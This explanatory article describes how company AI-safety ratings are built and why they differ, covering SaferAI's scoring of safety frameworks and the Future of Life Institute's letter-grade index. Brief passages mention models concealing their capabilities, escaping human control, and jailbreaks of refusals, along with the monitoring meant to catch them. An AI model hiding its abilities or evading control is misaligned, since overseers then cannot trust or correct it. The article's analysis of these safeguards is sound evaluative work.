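# Ratings of companies on AI risk management and responsible AI: how they are built and why they cannot be compared

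## What company AI ratings are and how a score is made

A company AI rating is a published score or grade for how well a company manages the risks of its AI models, how much it makes public about them, or how far it respects the rights of the people they affect. Most such ratings are indices, which combine several measurements into one result. Nonprofit organisations and university researchers produce most of these ratings. They do not need a company's consent, and they usually score even companies that decline to answer their questions.

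The main projects examine different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores the written policies in which twelve companies explain how they will limit catastrophic risks from their models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts gave nine AI companies letter grades. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) counts how many of 100 pieces of information each of 13 developers publishes about its main general-purpose model and the business around it. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) covers large technology companies' policies that affect privacy and freedom of expression. The AI Company Data Initiative, which produced Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's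 *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), collects information on almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, far beyond the AI industry. The Global Index on Responsible AI often appears in the same lists, but it scores countries, not companies, and a country's high score is not evidence about any particular company based there.

Investors are clearly among the users of these ratings. Two days after the Ranking Digital Rights results came out in April 2025, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2025) published a statement from investors dismayed at how little the large platforms had improved in three years. The digital rights group Access Now also used the results. Lawmakers have used ratings too. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition of their index contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models and to a bill in the US Congress. This is the raters' own account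 of their influence, though the bill's name, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, gives it some support.

Use by customers is more speculative. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a business that builds another company's model into its products could use a rating to see what operational or legal risks it is taking on, but they do not document anyone doing so. The rated companies do pay attention, and some developers set up internal procedures to prepare their reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the magazine of the IR Society (2025), a British body for investor relations, the Thomson Reuters Foundation offered its initiative to businesses as a way to benchmark their own use of AI.

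### From evidence to a number

Company raters took their basic method from country rankings. The standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, divides the work into ten steps. The core of a company rating takes six: choosing what to score, picking the indicators, gathering evidence, scoring each indicator, setting the weights, and adding up the scores.

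The unit of assessment is what the rater scores, which can be a document, a model, a service, a company or a country. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published. Its later ratings cover only the company's formal risk policy, partly because the old approach could favour large companies, which publish more than small ones. But a rating of a single policy goes out of date when the company revises it. SaferAI scored Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on a policy from May 2025. *Published company policies*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes five newer versions of that policy.

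The rater then chooses indicators, the single items it scores, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. Some raters call them criteria. A group of related indicators, such as those on governance, forms a domain. The OECD advises builders to start from what they want to measure rather than from the data they have, but company raters can only partly follow this advice. The Future of Life Institute based its choice of indicators on what outsiders can see. Companies rarely publish how much they spend on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), so the institute has no indicator for this spending and its grade leaves out an important safeguard.

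Evidence comes from three main sources. Public documents are the easiest to collect, but the company decides what goes into them. Surveys and direct requests can fill the gaps if companies answer. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition returned its questionnaire. Tests of the models depend least on what the company chooses to report, but they cover only the behaviour that testers thought to check.

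Raters must also decide how to score what a company doesn't disclose. Statisticians can sometimes fill in a missing value with an estimate from similar cases, but the OECD warns that this gets difficult when the value itself affects whether it is reported, as when rich households are less likely to report their income. Similarly, companies are plausibly less likely to disclose unflattering facts. Raters who score public documents therefore tend to treat missing information as a zero, which is simple and gives companies a reason to publish. But a zero may then mean either that a company does nothing or that it does a good deal without disclosing it.

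The rater then turns the evidence on each indicator into a number, and the numbers have to share a scale before anyone can add them. One common method, min-max normalisation, places each result between the worst and the best in the group:

scaled score = (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

Suppose companies' results on a safety test run from 60 to 90, and each is rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A company with 75 gets 0.5. If a newcomer enters with 30, the same 75 becomes 0.75, although the company hasn't changed. Raters of AI companies mostly avoid this problem by scoring against fixed descriptions. SaferAI has seven levels, from 0% for a practice missing from the policy to 100% for an exemplary one, and the Future of Life Institute gives its experts absolute standards for each letter grade. However, applying fixed descriptions requires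 judgement, and two careful readers can disagree on whether to give a vague paragraph 25% or 50%.

### Weights, and how they change the winner

The last two steps are weighting and adding up. A weight is the share that an indicator or domain contributes to the total. The usual formula is the weighted average:

S = sum(w × x) / sum(w)

Here S is the total score, x is the score on one indicator or domain, and w is its weight. The rater multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights. The division keeps S on the same scale as the individual scores.

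An invented example with two firms and two domains shows how much depends on w.

| | Disclosure | Governance | Total, weights 50% and 50% | Total, weights 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 38 |
| Firm B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 47 |

With equal weights, firm A scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 and firm B scores 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 45, so A leads. If disclosure counts for 30% and governance for 70%, A scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 and B scores 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 50 = 47, so B leads, although neither firm has changed. A leads only if disclosure counts for more than about 43% of the total, and the rater cannot determine from facts about the two firms whether it should. According to the OECD, weights are "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them.

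Equal weights are also a judgment, because they treat everything on the list as equally important. They can also give a topic more weight than anyone intended. Three of the four governance indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern whistleblowing, so equal weights within the domain would make whistleblowing three quarters of the governance grade. The Institute instead lets each expert decide what counts most within a domain, and then averages the domains equally. This avoids that problem, but readers cannot see the weights the experts had in mind.

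A weighted average also lets a strong result make up for a weak one. A reader who sees only firm A's overall score of 50 can't tell that it scored 20 on governance. Some index builders limit this by using a geometric average, which for two equally weighted domains means multiplying the scores and taking the square root. Firm A then gets 40 and firm B about 45, so B ranks higher even with equal weights. Whether good disclosure should make up for poor governance is again a matter of judgement. Publishing the score for each indicator along with the weights, as SaferAI does, lets readers who disagree recalculate the total. Apart from weights, raters also disagree because they cover different matters and measure the same matter differently.

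### Promises, disclosure, practice and model behaviour

The same arithmetic applies whether x stands for a promise, a disclosure, a practice or a model's behaviour. A company makes a promise if its policy says it will test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If the company publishes the test results, that is disclosure. Practice is what happened inside the company: whether its staff ran the tests, whether they had enough time and skill, and whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. Model behaviour is how the released model responds when a user asks for help with such a weapon.

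A company's score can depend on whether a rater looks at its commitments, its disclosures or its practice. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, committed in its policy to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues point out that it then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report those results. A rater who scored the policy would have given credit for the commitment, while one who looked for the results would have found none. Similarly, the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a developer a point for disclosing the carbon emissions from building its model, however large they are. This is a sensible way to measure transparency, but it doesn't measure environmental harm.

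Practice is the hardest of the four to score from outside. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal procedures but little documentation may score below one with weaker procedures but clearer documents. The Future of Life Institute tries to measure practice more directly, with one domain for the assessments companies have carried out and another for demonstrated results, including how models perform on safety tests. But it has to assume that official reports are truthful because it cannot check them. Its measures of model behaviour are also limited because standard tests miss many real harms, such as a chatbot's part in a user's self-harm.

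The OECD describes a similar confusion in innovation rankings, some of which add research spending (an input) to new products (an output). It argues that an index meant to measure performance should include only the output, or the output per unit of input. By the same reasoning, an index that consists mostly of promises measures promises, whatever its title. An index that mixes all four can still be informative, but two companies with the same total may have earned it in different ways.

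### Safety frameworks and the Seoul summit

Companies' promises about the most advanced AI are mostly in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its AI models. Most of the companies that write them are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and a few others followed.

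The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. On its opening day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists American firms such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, along with Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Companies that had not already published a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

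Under the commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate countermeasures. It should explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, it should not develop or deploy the model. An exception that matters for scoring allows companies to withhold details if disclosing them would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

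Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025 twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve name capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, and eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

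The frameworks have since gained some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework. Vague wording in a framework now affects what regulators can enforce as well as what raters can score.

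## SaferAI: scoring companies' written safety frameworks

SaferAI's researchers give each framework a percentage score on each of 65 indicators, which they call criteria. For Stelling and colleagues' paper, they assessed twelve companies, producing 780 scores, each with a quotation from the framework, a reason and a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and the business-focused developer Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These totals are low, but how bad they are depends on what would earn 100%.

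### A standard from aviation, nuclear power and banking

The indicators come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues. The paper adapts risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. Three of the people who wrote it also worked on the ratings, so SaferAI rates companies against its own standard.

The standard has four domains, each worth a quarter of the total:

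- Risk identification (9 indicators) is about how a company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet. It includes risk modelling, which means tracing the steps from a model's abilities to actual harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation (15 indicators) is about how much risk the company will accept and how it will know when it is near the limit.
- Risk treatment (21 indicators) is about the safeguards, and about checking that they keep working.
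- Risk governance (20 indicators) is about who decides, who can object and who audits.

Risk analysis starts from a risk tolerance, the most risk that a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a yearly chance below 1% of economic damage above $500 million.

Nobody can measure such a probability directly before a launch, so the company needs to measure other things instead. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the situation has become, usually by a model's score on a test of ability. (The company tracks these indicators, which are separate from SaferAI's 65.) OpenAI's indicator for AI that speeds up AI research is one of the few with a numerical threshold, which is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A key control indicator measures how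 well the safeguards work, for example by the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that fail.

An if-then rule links the two:

if key risk indicator ≥ r, then key control indicator ≥ c; otherwise, pause

Here r is the level at which the model would exceed the risk tolerance without further safeguards, and c is the strength of safeguards that brings the risk back under that tolerance.

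Suppose a company's risk modelling suggests that a model able to complete half of a set of professional hacking tasks would be too dangerous to release unless at least 99% of jailbreaks fail. Then r is 50% and c is 99%. If a new model completes 55% of the tasks and only 97% of jailbreaks fail in testing, the company has to hold the model back until it has improved the safeguards. It also has to explain why 50% and 99% are the right numbers.

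SaferAI looks for control thresholds for three kinds of safeguard. Containment measures prevent theft of the model's weights. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, stop users from misusing a released model. Assurance processes provide evidence that a model capable of causing harm on its own initiative won't do so.

With rules like these, an outsider could predict from the framework what the company will do, and would notice if it later raised r or lowered c. But nobody can yet justify the numbers. Engineers can estimate how often a jet engine fails because many engines have failed, but there is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. Stelling and colleagues accept part of this objection, calling their standard aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also argue that AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents, because some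 harms could be irreversible and a model might conceal what it can do. This is a good reason to plan ahead, but it doesn't make the probabilities easier to estimate, so a low score for risk analysis partly reflects the state of the science.

### How a framework gets its score

The seven levels on SaferAI's scale are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 10% if it barely acknowledges a topic, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% if only minor gaps remain. The steps are smaller near the ends because SaferAI thinks that distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. A few indicators offer more than one way to get a high score. For example, a company that doesn't run a robust evaluation itself can still get full marks if it has outside experts run one.

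SaferAI gives a lower score to "we may consider" than to "we will". It reasons that a framework should settle in advance what the company will do about a danger, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan. However, SaferAI does not deduct a fixed amount for tentative wording. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" and Google DeepMind lists measures that it "may include", and both got 50% for how precisely they define their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also got 50%, having given detailed measures for its lower safety level but only broad aims for the next one up.

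One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three domains. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies.

Anthropic's score for risk identification shows how the published weights work. The paper's appendix gives these figures:

| Part of the domain | Indicator or group | Weight within the part | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks (40%) | Covers the main risks in the literature | 50% | 50% |
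| | Justifies leaving out any risks | 50% | 25% |
| Unknown risks (20%) | Searches for them internally | 70% | 0% |
| | Has outsiders search for them | 30% | 0% |
| Risk modelling (40%) | Publishes a risk model for every risk | 40% | 25% |
| | Modelling method (three indicators) | 40% | 21.25% |
| | Has outsiders check the models | 20% | 50% |

The method score combines 25% for a precise method, 0% for using the findings of red teams (testers who attack the model to find its flaws) and 25% for putting the most severe and probable risks first. The calculation runs from the bottom up:

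method = 0.7 × 25 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × 25 = 21.25

known risks = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 25 = 37.5

risk modelling = 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 21.25 + 0.2 × 50 = 28.5

risk identification = 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4

Anthropic's scores for the other domains are 21%, 41% and 49%, and the average of all four is 34%.

Each indicator's share of the total is the product of the weights along its branch, and these shares are very uneven. Covering the main known risks is worth 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5% of the total. A promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report is worth 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.15, or about 0.2%. All twelve companies scored zero on that promise, but making it in exemplary form would barely raise a company's total. For a reader who thinks independent evaluation is essential, that row of the results is more useful than the total.

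### The results

| Company | Total | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
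| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every indicator | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

These figures come from the paper's main text. The appendix gives domain scores that differ by up to four points and puts Anthropic's total at 35%. Gaps of a point or two, such as those between Anthropic and OpenAI or between Meta and Google DeepMind, therefore mean very little. The nine-point gap between OpenAI and G42 is more reliable.

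All the companies score poorly in some of the same areas. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. None states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Meta came closest to a usable tolerance by describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent for each kind of risk. No company sets a clear numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate. The median score for assurance processes, which matter most if a model escapes human control, was 6%.

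Scores on other topics vary widely between companies. Amazon scored 74% for containment, with nearly three pages on security that name specific encryption standards, while xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 0%. Some low-ranked companies also have frameworks with strong parts. Naver came second to last overall but scored 90% for how often it will test its models, which is every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Cohere has one of the clearest procedures for ranking risks by likelihood and severity.

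Cohere's last place is partly due to a mismatch between its framework and SaferAI's standard. METR notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use, not only catastrophes. Cohere also argues that research on AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control is too immature to act on. SaferAI disagrees and marks it down. Someone who shares Cohere's view of these risks would see a company with a different purpose, though its score makes it look negligent.

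### What the 51% ceiling means

The bottom row of the table shows what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. They take the highest score any company got on each indicator and combine these scores using the normal weights. The result is 51%, nearly three times the median.

Every commitment behind the 51% is already in some company's published framework, so a company can hardly claim that such commitments can't be put in writing. For 24 of the 65 indicators, the top score belongs to a company outside the leading ones (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI).

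The size of the gap also varies plausibly by area. In governance the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%, which suggests that good practices exist but most companies haven't copied them. Banks, for example, have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 28%, so companies would gain little by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed may not exist yet.

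But the ceiling is weak evidence that any single company could reach 51%, and weaker evidence that doing so would make its models much safer. The ceiling is high partly because the best of twelve scores on each indicator is usually well above the middle one. If twelve frameworks were equally good and graders gave each one 10%, 25% or 50% at random on each indicator, each company's total would be near 28% and the ceiling near 50%, even though no company had anything to learn from another. Real scores are not random, and many of the differences are clear from the quotations, but any inconsistency in the grading still raises the ceiling.

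A company that adopted every top-scoring practice would also have an odd structure, with G42's management risk committee, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a board committee like Naver's and an outside trust like Anthropic's all overseeing the same decisions. Each has a rationale, but nobody has tried them together. Some of the best commitments may also have been easy to make. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they promise, so they can more easily write ambitious documents.

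### Changing editions, changing scores

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, were quite different. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, a TIME article from that month, SaferAI examined six companies' red teaming and their strategies for modelling threats and reducing risk, then scored each company out of 5. Anthropic scored highest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and the French developer Mistral were rated "very weak", and xAI scored 0.

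By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on the new edition, SaferAI had switched from rating all of a company's public documents to rating only its framework, and it gave scores as percentages. The old approach had given large companies an advantage, and SaferAI also worried that it could treat one-off work as a lasting commitment. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but if its framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still does it.

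The narrower scope is more consistent, but it spares companies that publish nothing from a low score. Mistral promised a framework at the Seoul summit but hadn't published one, so it dropped out of the ratings, while Cohere published a framework and came last. A company that cares about its reputation might conclude that publishing nothing is better than publishing a thin framework. SaferAI could fix this by giving a zero to companies that broke the promise. It currently names them only in a footnote.

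Scores on the new scale are not fully comparable with each other either. The Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's indicators in its own index, hosts some of the score sheets from July 2025. OpenAI makes a good test because its framework didn't change between that edition and the later paper. The Future of Life Institute still lists the version of April 2025 as the current one in its 2026 index. SaferAI's scores for it changed a lot:

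| OpenAI's framework | July 2025 | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main known risks | 50% | 75% |
| Justifies leaving out any risks | 10% | 50% |
| Publishes a risk model for every risk | 75% | 25% |
| Defines risk thresholds in words | 90% | 50% |
| Sets control thresholds for assurance | 90% | 50% |
| Total | 33% | 33% |

Changes in the standard explain some of this. The Future of Life Institute's sheet on risk analysis shows that in July 2025 a company had to define thresholds in words for "most" risks, while the later paper required them for all risks. But the indicator on publishing risk models is worded almost identically in both editions, and OpenAI's score on it fell by 50 points. The checklist behind the indicator may have changed, or the graders may have read the same pages more strictly. Either way, Stelling and colleagues' claim to keep their method fixed over time is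 too strong. OpenAI's total stayed at 33% only because the rises and falls cancelled out.

SaferAI concedes that scoring involves judgement, but says that several people reviewed each score, that they revised the scores until few disagreements remained, and that it publishes its reasoning so that others can check it. Publishing the reasoning is a strength, and few raters offer as much. Agreement within one team is less reassuring, because colleagues who talk until they agree may only have settled on a shared reading. The OpenAI comparison suggests that such a reading can shift considerably within a year or so. It would help if a second team independently scored a few of the same frameworks.

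The paper's scores are also no longer the latest. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. By then, several of the frameworks in the paper were out of date. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions of theirs that April.

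### Taking frameworks at their word

Taking frameworks at face value can underrate careful companies and overrate ones that break their promises. Stelling and colleagues answer that the indicators cover things a company ought to make public anyway, so a low score is fair if the framework describes inadequate risk management, even if the company is more careful in private. This approach suits a rating meant for accountability, since the public can't hold a company to a procedure it doesn't know about. It is less useful to an investor or customer who wants to know how likely an accident is, because a good procedure matters to them whether or not it is public.

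A score based on one document can also miss what a company has put in another. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but SaferAI scored only the older policy because the older one was more comprehensive. The March 2026 version of the framework defines the risks it covers partly in numbers, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for describing its risk tolerance with similar figures, and gave Anthropic 25% on the same indicator. If counting the framework had raised Anthropic's 25% to 50%, its total score would have risen by only about half a point, though the choice of document could matter more for other indicators.

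The authors also concede that they score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company could score well for defining clear danger thresholds but set them so high that no model reaches them in time. It could promise outside audits and then hire auditors who lack the skill or independence to find anything. This is probably the most serious limit, because a company could raise its score considerably through better drafting alone.

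Some indicators in the standard partly guard against badly chosen thresholds, which would be hard to defend, by requiring companies to justify their choices. For instance, a company may have to show that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Few companies now offer much justification of this kind, so these indicators mostly show that it is missing. They will become more useful if companies start to offer such justifications and SaferAI has to judge whether they are sound.

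### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. But the people who checked the scores all co-wrote the paper, so nobody independent of SaferAI reviewed G42's marks.

SaferAI's help could raise G42's scores even without favouritism, because people who know the marking scheme will probably include what it rewards when they help write a framework. G42 scores 90% for having a management committee for AI risk, against 25% for Meta and 10% or less for every other company. It also scores 90% for promising yearly external audits. These may be excellent practices, but the high scores are weaker evidence of G42's own thinking about risk than the same scores would be for a company that wrote its framework without SaferAI.

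The paper also scores G42's commitment to internal audits inconsistently, giving it 10% in one passage, 25% in another and 50% in the appendix. This looks more like careless editing than bias, since Microsoft's score for internal audits also varies, between 50% and 75%. Raising G42's score from 10% to 50% would add only one point to its total, and it ranks third either way.

Removing G42 also has little effect on the peer ceiling, which falls from 51% by about one and a half points if the next-best score is used on each indicator where G42 leads alone. The conflict of interest is therefore mainly a reason to be cautious about G42's own rank. SaferAI could address it by having outsiders score G42's framework, or by leaving G42 out of the ranking and publishing its scores separately.

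## The AI Safety Index: letter grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of seven outside experts score companies for its *AI Safety Index*, whereas SaferAI's own researchers do the scoring. The index also covers much more than written frameworks, including how models behave in tests, how companies treat whistleblowers and what their leaders say about catastrophic risk. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, scores nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and Mistral came last with an F.

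The institute chose the companies mainly by their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by their continuing investment in frontier models. It also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company and may have been included because of this rule. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. The index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and other companies that SaferAI rates, so Mistral's last place is among only nine companies.

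### What the index covers

The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) is about the tests a company has run on its main model. Reviewers look at evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and at human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm.
- Current harms (9 indicators) includes models' results on safety benchmarks, the watermarking of AI-generated content and the privacy of users' data.
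- Safety frameworks (4 indicators) uses SaferAI's four domains, but the panel does its own grading.
- Existential safety (4 indicators) is about preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It includes a company's strategy for keeping control and the monitoring of models that its own staff use.
- Governance and accountability (4 indicators) looks at whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and at its treatment of whistleblowers.
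- Information sharing (10 indicators) includes the publication of system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), the reporting of serious incidents and lobbying on safety laws.

The 2026 edition adds two indicators under current harms, one of which covers major safety incidents and how the company responded. This is a useful check on promises, but the incidents are hard to compare. xAI's entry describes how Grok produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. Mistral's describes hackers stealing 450 of its code repositories, which mostly harmed Mistral itself. Widely used products also have more chances to go wrong and attract more reporters, so a short entry is weak evidence that a company's models are safer.

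The other new indicator is military use, for which the evidence includes each company's defence contracts and the limits it sets on them. According to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic, whose "questionable military engagements" they criticised. Their concerns included a reported link between its Claude model and a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link. Yet Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while xAI has publicly stressed what its models can do for soldiers rather than any limits. Anthropic still got the best grade in the domain, so the criticism can't have lowered its grade much, but letting reviewers decide what matters risks this kind of uneven attention.

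### From evidence sheets to a grade

The institute's staff collect company documents, benchmark results, news reports and answers to a questionnaire. They sort this material into one evidence sheet per domain, which gives the facts on all nine companies for each indicator. The sheets also summarise relevant laws, and a separate briefing covers Chinese regulation. The institute sent everything to the panel on 3 June.

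Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well. For governance, a reviewer reads the sheet, decides how much each indicator should count, and gives each company a single letter for the whole domain. A short scale describes what each letter means, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. In governance, a C means basic accountability that is unclear or inconsistently applied, and an F means no credible accountability.

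The institute then converts the letters into numbers on the American grade point scale:

| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

It averages twice:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

total score = average of the six domain scores

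The six domains have equal weight but different numbers of indicators, so some indicators count for much more than others. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four governance indicators makes up about 4% of the total (1/4 × 1/6), while each of the ten information-sharing indicators makes up under 2% (1/10 × 1/6).

Experts grading a whole domain have an advantage over a checklist because they can notice when a company has a good policy but a bad record. For example, reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

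Outsiders can't check the result. The institute publishes the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. They clearly disagreed in places, such as on companies that publish almost nothing about governance. Some reviewers found little to evaluate there, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies.

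The letter grades also don't show gaps in the evidence. Meta's Muse Spark model has no results for any of the four benchmark indicators under current harms, so Meta's D- there is based on the other five indicators. For xAI, the sheets use Grok 4.1 for dangerous capabilities, Grok 4.2 for the protection of safeguards and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks, so its grade describes the company over several months rather than any one model.

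### The results

| Company | Total | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
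| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not rated | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leaders are well ahead of everyone else, and the largest gap in the ranking is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are nearly tied.

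Companies did worst on existential safety. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than people, and gave them some credit mainly for their research and support of outside researchers. One reviewer criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The leaders also fell short in risk assessment. The panel found no human uplift trials for any of the main models and almost no independent review of companies' own evaluations.

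### Why the letters don't add up

Anyone who recalculates a total from the published letters gets the wrong answer. For Anthropic, the six letters give:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published total is 2.66. The institute calculates it from the unrounded domain scores, and it seems to round those scores down when it turns them into letters. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's score for risk assessment as 2.54, which is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but OpenAI got a C+. A C+ therefore covers everything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Recalculating from letters uses the bottom of each range, and all nine totals come out too low.

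The difference matters most at the bottom of the table, because an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral's five Fs and a D- would average 0.12, but its overall score is 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have graded it above an F in a domain where the table shows an F.

Two of the institute's headline findings also depend on rounding down. It reports that no company scored above a C+, but Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B- and would become one if scores were rounded to the nearest grade. It also reports that three companies failed, but rounding to the nearest grade would give xAI and DeepSeek a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Rounding down is legitimate, but the institute should explain it. Its report gives OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

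OpenAI fell from C+ to C on a small change in score, from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28, because a C+ starts at 2.3. If five reviewers grade a domain and one lowers OpenAI from C+ to C, the domain score drops by 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 and the total by 0.01. Three such changes would explain the whole fall. Between the two editions, the governance researcher Robert Trager joined the panel and the institute added its two new indicators, so the score could easily have moved this much without any change at OpenAI.

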